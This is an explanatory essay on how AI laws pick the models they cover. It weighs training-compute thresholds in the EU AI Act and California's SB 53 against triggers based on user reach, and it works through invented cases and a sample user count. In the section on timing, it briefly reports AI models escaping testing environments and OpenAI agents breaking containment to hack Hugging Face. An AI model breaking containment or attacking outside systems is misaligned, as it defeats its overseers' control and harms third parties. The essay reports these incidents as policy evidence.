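# Regulating AI by Scale of Deployment or by Technical Capability

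## What a regulatory trigger is and what "scale" can mean

Governments that regulate advanced AI usually single out some companies, models or services for extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents, and leave the rest alone. A regulatory trigger is the measurable condition that determines which ones are covered. Most existing rules use a technical trigger, which covers a model once its developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train it. The alternative is to wait for mass use and set the threshold at some number of users, customers, dollars or running copies. The two approaches can cover quite different companies, since a mediocre model may have far more users than a very capable one.

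A regulatory trigger is the condition that determines whom a law covers. It doesn't have to include a number. "Anyone who sells an AI system" is a trigger, but a very wide one that covers a student selling a weekend project as well as the largest laboratories. Most legislators want something narrower and usually use a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever lies above it. Thresholds are common in other fields of law. American labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Risk mostly rises gradually, but a threshold changes the rules at a single point, so any threshold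 will misjudge some cases near it.

The trigger does not settle what a covered company must do. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for rules triggered by features of the company, and they point out that the same trigger could lead to anything from a few public disclosures to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face. The trigger and the duties can also concern different things. A statute could cover any developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and then regulate that developer's conduct as a whole, including how it screens staff for saboteurs and guards its secret algorithms. An objection to the trigger is therefore separate from an objection to the duties. For example, proof that training computation is a poor measure of danger would not be an argument against safety testing.

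People do confuse whether a rule covers a model with whether that model is dangerous, and the law sometimes encourages this. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies the label "systemic risk" to the models with the heaviest duties, which makes a coverage threshold look like a finding of danger. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the Act should state its coverage thresholds separately from its criteria for systemic risk, because models outside the thresholds can produce systemic risk too.

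### Models, services and the companies behind them

Measuring scale requires first defining what is being counted. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) reviews existing definitions and distinguishes models from systems. A model is a set of trained parameters (the numbers adjusted in training, also called weights) together with the architecture that specifies how to calculate with them. It cannot interact with the world by itself. A system combines one or more models with an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, along with anything else the builder connects, such as standing instructions, filters or a database.

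A service, such as ChatGPT, is a system that a company keeps running for others to use. The model behind ChatGPT at a given moment might be gpt-4o-2024-08-06, an example from *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. The study notes that ordinary users often do not know which model they are talking to. One service can switch between several models and one model can be used in hundreds of services, so the number of users depends on whether you count those of the service or those of the model.

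The split can decide who goes to prison. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because the components they had added drew out the material.

The developer is whoever trains the model, and the host is whoever runs it so that users can reach it. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but Amazon hosts Anthropic's Claude, and the company Replicate hosts Meta's Llama. Sources use different terms for these roles. Röttger and colleagues call the host the "model provider". The AI Act's definitions, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, use "provider" for whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. They use "deployer" for whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. *Beyond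 Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds two roles, the end user and the person who modifies a model or builds software around it. A rule for one of these parties may depend on a number that only another party knows.

That problem is worst for open-weight models, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines as models whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. Whoever downloads one can run and change it without asking the developer.

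The last term is the instance, one running copy of a model. Any rule about instances has to specify how to count them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) treats two people using ChatGPT at the same time as having separate instances, even though the same system serves both, and counts a new branch when a user regenerates a reply. An engineer might prefer to count the sets of weights loaded onto machines, which would give a much smaller number because each set can handle many conversations at once.

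### The California typology

Bommasani and colleagues sort possible thresholds for AI developers into four kinds by what each measures. Each kind has a parallel in older law.

| Property measured | Possible threshold for AI | Parallel elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US workplace safety rules partly exempt firms with at most 10 employees from injury logs |
| The cost of the model | Computation or money spent on training | US clean-air permits apply from 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
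| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Its impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with 45 million monthly users |

By default, they advise matching the threshold to the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups should use headcount or revenue, one that fears misuse of a particular ability should test for that ability, and one that fears large-scale disruption from adoption should measure impact.

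Bommasani and colleagues are skeptical of thresholds based on the developer. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a hugely influential model, and Anthropic and OpenAI might look small by headcount, while a giant firm in another industry that is only trying out AI would look enormous. This conflicts only partly with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for a company-level trigger. Bommasani and colleagues warn against customary business metrics that ignore the particulars of AI, and the metric Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, spending on AI research, is at least specific to AI. On cost-based thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training computation should not be used alone and that, if legislators use it at all, it works best as a simple first filter.

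They call thresholds based on downstream impact promising, along with thresholds based on tests of a model's risks. Both connect directly to the harms that policy is supposed to reduce, but both are hard to apply. With risk tests, it is unclear whose to trust. With impact, the developer may not have the figures, especially when the model is open, so someone would have to build other ways to monitor the market. They add that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount. A model that helps decide who gets a job or a flat can have a large impact even with a modest number of users, which a threshold based only on user numbers would miss.

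### Five measures of scale

"Scale of deployment" is several quantities, and they can move independently.

Reach is the number of people who interact directly with a given model or service in a given period. Röttger and colleagues count a person who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote or whose spam filter runs on a model. They argue that including such indirect users would count every internet user toward the reach of every major model, making the number useless. A regulator still has to set the period (a month is common) and the minimum number of requests that counts as "use". It also has to accept some error where a service needs no account, since one person can appear under several internet addresses.

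Business customers are the firms and programmers who buy access to a model, mostly through an API, which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The AI Act mentions a figure of 10,000 registered business users. This count is a poor guide to how many people use a model, because a customer may be one researcher or a company whose own app has millions of users. It is a better guide to dependence, meaning how many businesses would be disrupted if the model failed.

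Money can mean revenue or spending. Revenue reflects sales, though loosely, because a free service can have a vast audience and little income, and a conglomerate's revenue includes everything else it sells. Research spending reflects a company's effort to build something, perhaps years before anyone uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold measures size, but it is closer to a measure of capability than of deployment.

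The number of running instances is the measure of scale that people most often forget. One user can run thousands of instances, and a firm can run them without any outside users. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a system of dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel on one task is safer than a single large model just because each small one took less computation to train. Ansari examined the EU, American and British schemes built around training computation and found that running a model triggers no duty under any of them. Inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model, might serve as a proxy for the number of instances, but only a rough one, because a single instance also uses more when it spends longer on a task.

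Counting downloaded copies works only for models with open weights. Röttger and colleagues reject this measure, even though download counts are public on websites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models. A download count cannot show how many people used a model last month, whether use has since fallen, or how much of it took place in the EU. A copy forgotten on a laptop counts the same as one that a hosting company uses to serve a million customers.

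Suppose a small firm buys API access to a closed model and builds a homework app that three million pupils use. The model's developer has gained one business customer. The firm has three million users but, if the app is free, hardly any revenue. The number of running instances rises sharply after school and falls at bedtime, while the number of downloaded copies of the weights stays at zero. A statute that regulated "large-scale deployment" without specifying which of these measures counts would leave its trigger largely undefined.

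### What makes a trigger good

The most obvious test of a trigger is whether it tracks the risk it is meant to address, but this can conflict with the test that someone can measure it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three candidates. Training computation is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk. A model's capabilities are a better proxy but harder to evaluate. Risk itself, estimated as the likelihood and severity of harm, would be ideal, but the estimates are still highly unreliable. The paper recommends computation as an initial filter and capabilities as the main trigger for safety measures, with risk estimates helping to decide where to set the capability thresholds. User counts are hard to place in this ranking because a host can measure them fairly well, but they don't indicate the worst harm any one user could do.

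Officials also have to be able to apply the measure. Sun and colleagues, drawing on guides to legal drafting, say a legal definition should let a non-specialist decide from the text alone what it covers, using features that someone can observe or document.

Triggers also differ in when they can be measured, which Bommasani and colleagues call the "determination time". A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, but it can test capabilities only once a model exists and count users only after release. A duty that must be met before the determination time is nearly useless. There is little point in requiring a company to handle its training data carefully if it learns only two years after training that the rule covers it.

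A good trigger is also hard to game, and the ways to game it depend on what it measures. If it measures money, a developer might split itself into several companies, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, because banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and so few companies work at the frontier that a split would be conspicuous. They are more worried about triggers based on dangerous properties of models, which would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. The simplest way for a company to avoid a rule is to decide that it isn't covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York to show that a rule can lose its effect when each company alone makes that judgment, so they want triggers to use quantities that outsiders can check.

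Finally, a trigger should exclude companies that pose little risk, partly out of fairness to small firms. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that badly scoped rules can entrench the largest providers, who find compliance easiest. It also suggests that computation may matter more in rules for developers, and the number of users in rules for deployers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that governments have few people who understand frontier AI, and that every harmless company a trigger covers takes up some of their time.

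One number is unlikely to do well on all of this, and Bommasani and colleagues do not expect it to. They want regulators to be able to adjust the metric's value and to replace the metric when the technology changes.

### Four invented cases

The following cases are all invented. They are extreme on purpose, so that the measures of scale come apart.

**Case A.** A laboratory has trained one of the most capable models in the world. The model has 2,000 users, and the laboratory has vetted all of them.

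**Case B.** A company runs a chatbot on an older model that is much less capable than the best models. In the EU alone, 60 million people use it each month.

In **Case C**, a developer publishes its model's weights but offers no service, so it has no users of its own. About 300 hosts run the model for their customers.

**Case D.** A firm runs 100,000 instances of a model for its own business. Nobody outside the firm has access to them.

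## Training compute as the usual trigger

Applying a compute threshold requires a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. The developer can calculate this by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 would take roughly 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. The developer can also estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), so a model with 100 billion parameters would pass 10^25 after about 17 trillion tokens.

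The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The United States had a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations under an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

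California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10^26, covering models trained on a broad data set with more than that many operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes made after the original training run, according to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick. Under the definitions on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, developers are covered once they start training a model and intend to use that much compute. An analysis by the California Assembly explains that developers that pass only the compute threshold must publish just a high-level transparency report, while those that also have over $500 million in revenue must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic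 risks. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler's main argument has three steps. More training compute predictably lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data it has not seen; researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer never intended. Each relationship is weaker than the one before, and Heim and Koessler accept this, calling compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They add that people will probably use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so compute also roughly predicts a model's reach, which bears on the choice between technical and deployment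 triggers.

Their other arguments are practical. The compute figure is available early, and the company renting out the chips can confirm it without seeing any trade secrets. The threshold is hard to evade, because training with less compute generally produces a weaker model. Compute also costs money, so the burden of regulation falls on developers who can afford to bear it.

Heim and Koessler, like Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, argue that compute should serve only as a first filter. Crossing the compute threshold should trigger government notification and testing of the model, and the test results should determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler allow for precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the regulator can lift them later if they prove unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all.

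Because the compute threshold only selects models for testing, the common complaint that many large models are harmless is not a serious objection. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer pays for some tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because it never reaches the testing stage and even careful tests can't catch it. The most important objections are therefore about the models the threshold misses.

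### Small models that reason well

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. They gave three reasons: the scaling laws describe pre-training, later adjustments usually added only about 1% to the compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and developers adjust a model so many times that measuring again after each round would be impractical. But they also reported estimates that these later improvements could be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, in which case any measure based on compute would understate their effect.

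In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1-mini, a small model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI reported that it scored 70% on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 45% for the larger o1-preview. OpenAI did not publish either model's training compute, so this early example only suggests that size had become a poor guide to capability, at least in mathematics.

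Better evidence came later from two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they had roughly the same loss after pre-training but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. A rule that counted only pre-training could have treated the two models as near equals.

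The EU and California avoided this mistake. California counts reinforcement learning toward the total, and a recital in the AI Act (a passage explaining the law's intent) suggests including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. On this point, the legislators' choice has held up better than Heim and Koessler's advice. But a cumulative total still counts every operation equally, although an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one spent on training on more web pages.

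### Computation at run time

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised a deeper difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that a developer or user can make up for a smaller training run by spending more compute each time the model works on a task. The model can then reason for longer or try many solutions and keep the best. Drawing on earlier estimates, Ord says that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. For a rough conversion, Ord takes a value inside that range:

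effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If someone runs a model trained with 10^24 operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold) using 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform about as well as a model trained with nearly 10^27. It would have moved from well below the EU's threshold to well above California's without any more training. With the lowest estimate of the conversion rate (0.5 instead of 0.7), it would only just reach 10^26.

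In early 2025, many methods stopped improving after a certain amount of extra inference, and the gains were largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. But that limit was rising quickly. OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations while technically staying below that threshold.

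Adding inference compute to the legal total would correct the undercount, but the total would no longer be a fixed property of the model. A regulator can determine training compute once, whereas inference compute depends on what each user does with the model, so the same weights could be below the threshold one day and above it the next. As a possible solution, Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would keep the trigger tied to the model, but the rule would be more complicated and the boundary less obvious.

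A user count wouldn't help much here either. If a model uses a hundred times as much inference compute per task, the same chips can serve only about a hundredth as many tasks at once. The most strongly boosted version of a model may well be one that a handful of people use on a few important problems.

Ord also considered what would happen if developers spent the extra inference during training. A model could reason at length to produce good solutions, and the developer could then train a new model to reach the same solutions directly. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, learning to predict the moves that an earlier version found only after a long search. A law that counts all the compute used to develop a model, including the compute used to generate synthetic data, would count much of this inference.

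Part of Ord's starting point now looks dated. Ord wrote after reports that scaling pre-training beyond GPT-4 no longer brought worthwhile gains. But charts in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, show pre-training loss continuing to fall for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Inference compute supplemented better pre-training rather than replacing it. The objection to compute thresholds still holds, because it depends only on the possibility of substituting one kind of compute for the other.

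### A fixed line and a moving industry

A fixed compute threshold will cover more models every year as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in large training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, if a threshold were set at the compute of the largest training run, the largest run would use 16 times that amount after two years and 64 times after three.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models fixed compute thresholds would cover. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. For a threshold that moved with the industry, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was a steady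 14 to 16 new models a year. But developers would need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs to tell whether the law applied to them, and companies tend to keep those figures secret.

The compute threshold is now disputed in Washington. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill that would set it at 10^25 FLOPs. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) describes the bill as Anthropic's draft and quotes his warning that it will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks later said that the leading models use about 100 times as much compute as the threshold, and *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts them at roughly 10^27. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, is also circulating, and *Policy can still work on short timelines*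 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a new version in November.

A few days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released figures that point the other way. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with the same figure. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and relays a clarification on X that the totals include reinforcement learning. So the totals aren't low because they leave out the later stages of training.

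Another commenter in the same thread guessed that Anthropic's largest models did exceed 10^26 operations, and one such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53. But duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover models trained below the threshold, however capable they were. A developer that trained only models below the threshold could advance the state of the art and remain outside the law altogether.

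Kaplan's figures suggest that many leading models may fall between 10^25 and 10^26, which makes a threshold of 10^26 look too high and one of 10^25 look more reasonable than Sacks suggested. If the draft bill is Anthropic's own, the company has a stake in the conclusion about 10^25. The figures also somewhat weaken Kumar and Manning's forecast, because anyone who relies on inflated public estimates of training compute will count too many models above the threshold.

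Lowering the threshold is the obvious response, and Heim and Koessler cite better algorithms as a reason to do it. They also cite a reason to raise it, which is that cheaper training brings smaller developers over any fixed line. Both changes are happening at once. Ord estimates that the cost of training a model of GPT-4's level falls about fourfold a year, so a training run that cost $100 million would cost under $2 million three years later. In 2024 a single threshold could cover the most capable models and spare small companies, because only rich companies could train such models. As the link between capability and wealth weakens, legislators have to decide whether they care more about covering the most capable models or sparing small companies.

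When training needs less compute, the amount used is also harder to check. BackslashN notes that plans for international agreements rely on monitoring the large computing clusters that advanced training requires, and a developer that needs less compute can use a cluster too small to be monitored. California has at least scheduled a regular review of its definitions. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to send the legislature recommendations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

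### "Too late to catch potential dangers"

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in Transformer, argues against replacing compute with user counts, which a legislature might consider given these failures. It appeared just after Governor Gavin Newsom of California questioned whether cost and computation were a sensible basis for regulation. The article argues that number of users, "demonstrated impact" and money spent on a model all track its performance even less well than compute does, and that many such measures become available only after release, which is "too late to catch potential dangers".

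The argument concerns what Transformer calls "anticipated risks", dangerous abilities that models lack today but may soon acquire, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. Transformer proposed a threshold between the training compute of GPT-4 and that expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above it, and governments would restrict only the models that failed. If no dangerous abilities appeared, the threshold would be raised.

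The timing objection is strong for this kind of risk, because a model that can help with a weapon has that ability before it has any users. Recent incidents support this objection. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. But an early trigger would not have been enough by itself. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

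Transformer also argues persuasively that without any threshold, every new model, including a start-up's, would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities. That worry was hypothetical in 2024, but California's November 2026 recommendations include baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, along with independent testing. Whether that would hurt start-ups depends on how demanding the standards turn out to be.

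The article is weakest on the models that a compute line misses. It relied on the observation that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a fair summary of the field in 2024, but Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with models below 10^26, so a line there may not catch the frontier. Transformer did foresee trouble from reasoning models like o1 and offered two remedies. One was to count the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California now does, or for inference. Counting inference brings back the timing problem, because nobody knows how much compute it will take until people are using the model. The other remedy, which Transformer itself called a bit of a fudge, was to cover any model with abilities similar to those of models above the line, as some versions of SB 1047 (the California bill that Newsom vetoed) did. Someone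 would then have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it.

The timing objection also does not apply to every measure of size. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of research spending can take effect as early as a compute threshold. Some harms arise only through use. Transformer concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as non-consensual sexual imagery and racial bias, which models well below any frontier can cause. Heim and Koessler likewise reject user numbers as a first filter because the numbers arrive too late, but suggest pairing them with compute so that regulators also cover the most widely used models.

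## Reach as a criterion in the EU AI Act

On paper, the EU's AI Act already considers both training compute and user numbers. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk, and it also lets the European Commission designate models as posing such risk by its own decision. Reach is one of the grounds the Commission may use, but the text leaves unclear whether it is enough by itself, and the threshold of 10,000 business users has much less effect than it appears to.

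### Capability, reach or either

According to *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Some of the risks it lists, such as help with developing weapons, require a capable model. Others, such as disinformation and discriminatory content, could come from a mediocre model if enough people use it.

The binding definition in Article 3(65) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) is narrower. A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. Reach can therefore make a risk serious, but the risk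 must come from high-impact capabilities, which Recital 111 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, the old chatbot in Case B cannot pose a systemic risk, regardless of how many users it has.

One sentence on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page uses both capability and reach as criteria. Its premise is that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but it counts a model as presenting such risks if it has those capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The reach criterion doesn't follow from the premise, because if systemic risks come from high capabilities, a weak model cannot create one by becoming popular.

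The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways to classify a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Under point (b), the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". Point (a) sets out only capabilities, so the Commission has no stated level of impact to compare with.

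A developer that the Commission designated for reach alone would surely cite the definition, and recitals cannot override a law's articles. The Commission could reply that point (b) is also in an article, and that the words "or an impact" would be pointless if impact were never enough. The Commission's argument looks somewhat stronger. Still, user numbers would matter under the strict reading too, as supporting evidence about a model that is nearly as capable as the best.

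The European Commission's explanations only partly support the broad reading. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the Commission writes that a model may pose systemic risks because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the internal market "for other reasons". But in its list of frequently asked questions, it also justifies the compute threshold partly by reach, since so much computation indicates that a model could significantly affect the market. Heim and Koessler similarly observed that compute roughly predicts how widely people will use a model. This holds for popular frontier models but not for Case B.

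### Ten thousand business users

Annex XIII (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists seven criteria for a designation. Five concern the model: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and results on tests of its capabilities, including its autonomy and access to tools. The other two concern users. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users based in the EU have access to the model. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

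The presumption at 10,000 business users is much weaker than the one at 10^25 FLOP. Above the compute threshold, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, which are enough for the systemic-risk label unless the developer can show that its model is an exception. The presumption based on business users is only that the model meets one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to make an overall assessment and decide whether to act.

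No one has to tell the European Commission when a model passes 10,000 business users. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the duty to notify within two weeks covers only models that qualify through their capabilities. The developer may not know the number of business users, because Annex XIII does not limit the count to the developer's own customers, and businesses that reach the model through another host could count too. The trigger is therefore the Commission's decision, and the user count is a reason for making it.

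The wording also produces some odd results. If the company in Case B sells only to consumers, it has no business users, so the presumption never applies. Its 60 million users matter only under point (g), which sets no threshold. But a modest model that 10,000 small accountancy firms have signed up to try would trigger the presumption even if most of them never sent a request, because the test is availability, not use. This test makes some sense if the legislators were worried about how many businesses depend on a model, but little sense as a measure of influence on the public.

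The designation procedure is slow to account for a fall in user numbers. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation only after six months, and only with new and detailed reasons. If a model lost most of its users a month after designation, its developer would have to wait another five months before asking.

### Small biases and many users

The study by Röttger and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to make the reach criterion usable. It is one of six external studies that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released in October 2025 to inform how the EU applies the Act. Its conclusions are the researchers' own and do not bind the Commission.

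Röttger and colleagues look for risks that exist only when one particular model is widely used. Their threat model starts with the fact that a chatbot affects what information its users see and how it frames that information. The effect on any one person may be slight and gradual, but across millions of people it can add up to an effect on society. They give four examples:

- A model that tends to argue against AI regulation could sway some of the voters who ask about it.
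- A model that falls back on gender stereotypes when it writes stories could reinforce them.
- A model steeped in American norms could make other cultures more alike, and serve people from those cultures less well.
- A model that gives misleading answers about climate change could spread misconceptions.

Any reasonably capable language model can be biased, not just a frontier model. The harm comes from ordinary requests by users with no malicious intent, so safeguards that block dangerous questions would not help.

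Suppose a biased model changes the vote of one in every 1,000 users in a referendum. It would change two votes in Case A, with 2,000 users, and 60,000 in Case B, with 60 million users, which could decide a close result. Because the bias is the same in both cases, testing the model alone could not reveal this difference.

Röttger and colleagues do not measure any such effect, but they write that risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now" because so many people already use these models. That conclusion is a bit too quick, since the harm also depends on how much a biased answer changes what people believe and on whether the biases of different models cancel out.

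Biases in different models may also reinforce each other. If three chatbots with 20 million users each share a bias, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar text, the effect on society could be about the same as that of one chatbot with 60 million users. But each would have only a third as many users to count toward a reach threshold. Röttger and colleagues reasonably consider models one at a time because the Act regulates them that way, but this approach can miss their combined effect.

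Röttger and colleagues are more modest about severity. They write that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", whereas a sufficiently capable model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. The likelihood and severity of those dangers are disputed, while the harms from reach are milder and probably already here. This seems right for bias. But the paper deliberately leaves out models in critical settings such as hospitals, infrastructure and finance, as well as the disruption of labour markets by AI in general. A fault in a model that many hospitals rely on could do sudden and serious damage, so the paper's conclusion shouldn't be applied to every kind of wide deployment.

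### How the count would work

Röttger and colleagues want hosts to do the counting. They define hosts broadly to include an app maker who rents access to someone else's model and a company that offers a model only to its own employees. They exempt people who run a model just for themselves, since these people would hardly affect a total in the millions.

Every month, a host would report three numbers for each general-purpose model it offers:

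1. the registered users of its websites and apps who sent the model more than N requests
2. the internet addresses that sent more than N requests without an account
3. the users who made more than N requests through an API.

The study leaves N open. N should be above one, to exclude people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. For APIs, Röttger and colleagues reject the simpler measures of counting access keys or counting requests. One customer can create many keys or send millions of requests, and a key isn't tied to a particular model.

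Even the better API measure undercounts users, because an app with a vast audience still counts as one customer. Under the proposed remedy, the app maker would report its own users, and the regulator would add up the reports from all hosts to get a monthly total for each model.

The scheme has two thresholds. The first determines which hosts have to report, based on a host's total users across all its general-purpose models. Röttger and colleagues expect this threshold to be in the thousands, which they think would bring in hundreds of hosts. They prefer a user count to a test of revenue or headcount because a small company can have a large audience. Once covered, a host would keep reporting until it could show that it had dropped below the threshold. The second threshold applies to a model's total users across all hosts. It would be in the millions, and crossing it would count as evidence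 of systemic risk alongside the other criteria.

The proposal gives no exact figure for either threshold because nobody has the data to set one. It offers only a guess that a few hosts serve most users and a few models have most of the audience. To find out, the regulator could collect reports for several months before fixing the thresholds, then adjust the reporting threshold to capture, say, 90% of users or the 100 largest hosts.

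Röttger and colleagues reject web searches, press coverage, academic citations and "stars" on the software site GitHub for the same reason they reject downloads. These figures are already public and would be much easier to use, but they measure popularity, not current use in the EU. Some don't exist for closed models, and a company could inflate others by flooding forums with posts. Surveys are a problem because users often don't know which model they are using. Even if they did, the regulator would have to question a large, representative sample across the EU about once a month to learn something that most hosts already track.

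### An invented count with three hosts

Suppose a regulator sets the trigger at five million monthly users in the EU, and three hosts offer the same model. The first is its developer, which runs a chatbot and an API. The second is a cloud company that offers the model only through an API. The third is the firm with the homework app and three million pupils, which now rents the model from the cloud company.

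| Host | Registered users | Addresses without an account | API users | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Developer | 2,400,000 | 300,000 | 40,000 | 2,740,000 |
| Cloud company | 0 | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Homework app | 3,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000,000 |
| **All hosts** | **5,400,000** | **300,000** | **55,000** | **5,755,000** |

The total is above the trigger, but it counts some people twice. Say that 500,000 of the pupils also use the developer's chatbot, that 20,000 programmers use both the chatbot and the developer's API, and that the 300,000 addresses belong to only 200,000 people because some connect from home and from work. The homework firm also appears as one of the cloud company's API users. Without these duplicates, the total is 5,755,000 − 500,000 − 20,000 − 100,000 − 1 = 5,134,999, which is still above five million.

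Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall. That is reasonable for a model with 50 million users, but double counting could push a model near the threshold over it. If 700,000 pupils also used the chatbot, the corrected number would be 4,934,999, and the model would have crossed the threshold only because those pupils were counted twice. The regulator could not correct the error from the monthly totals, because they contain no names.

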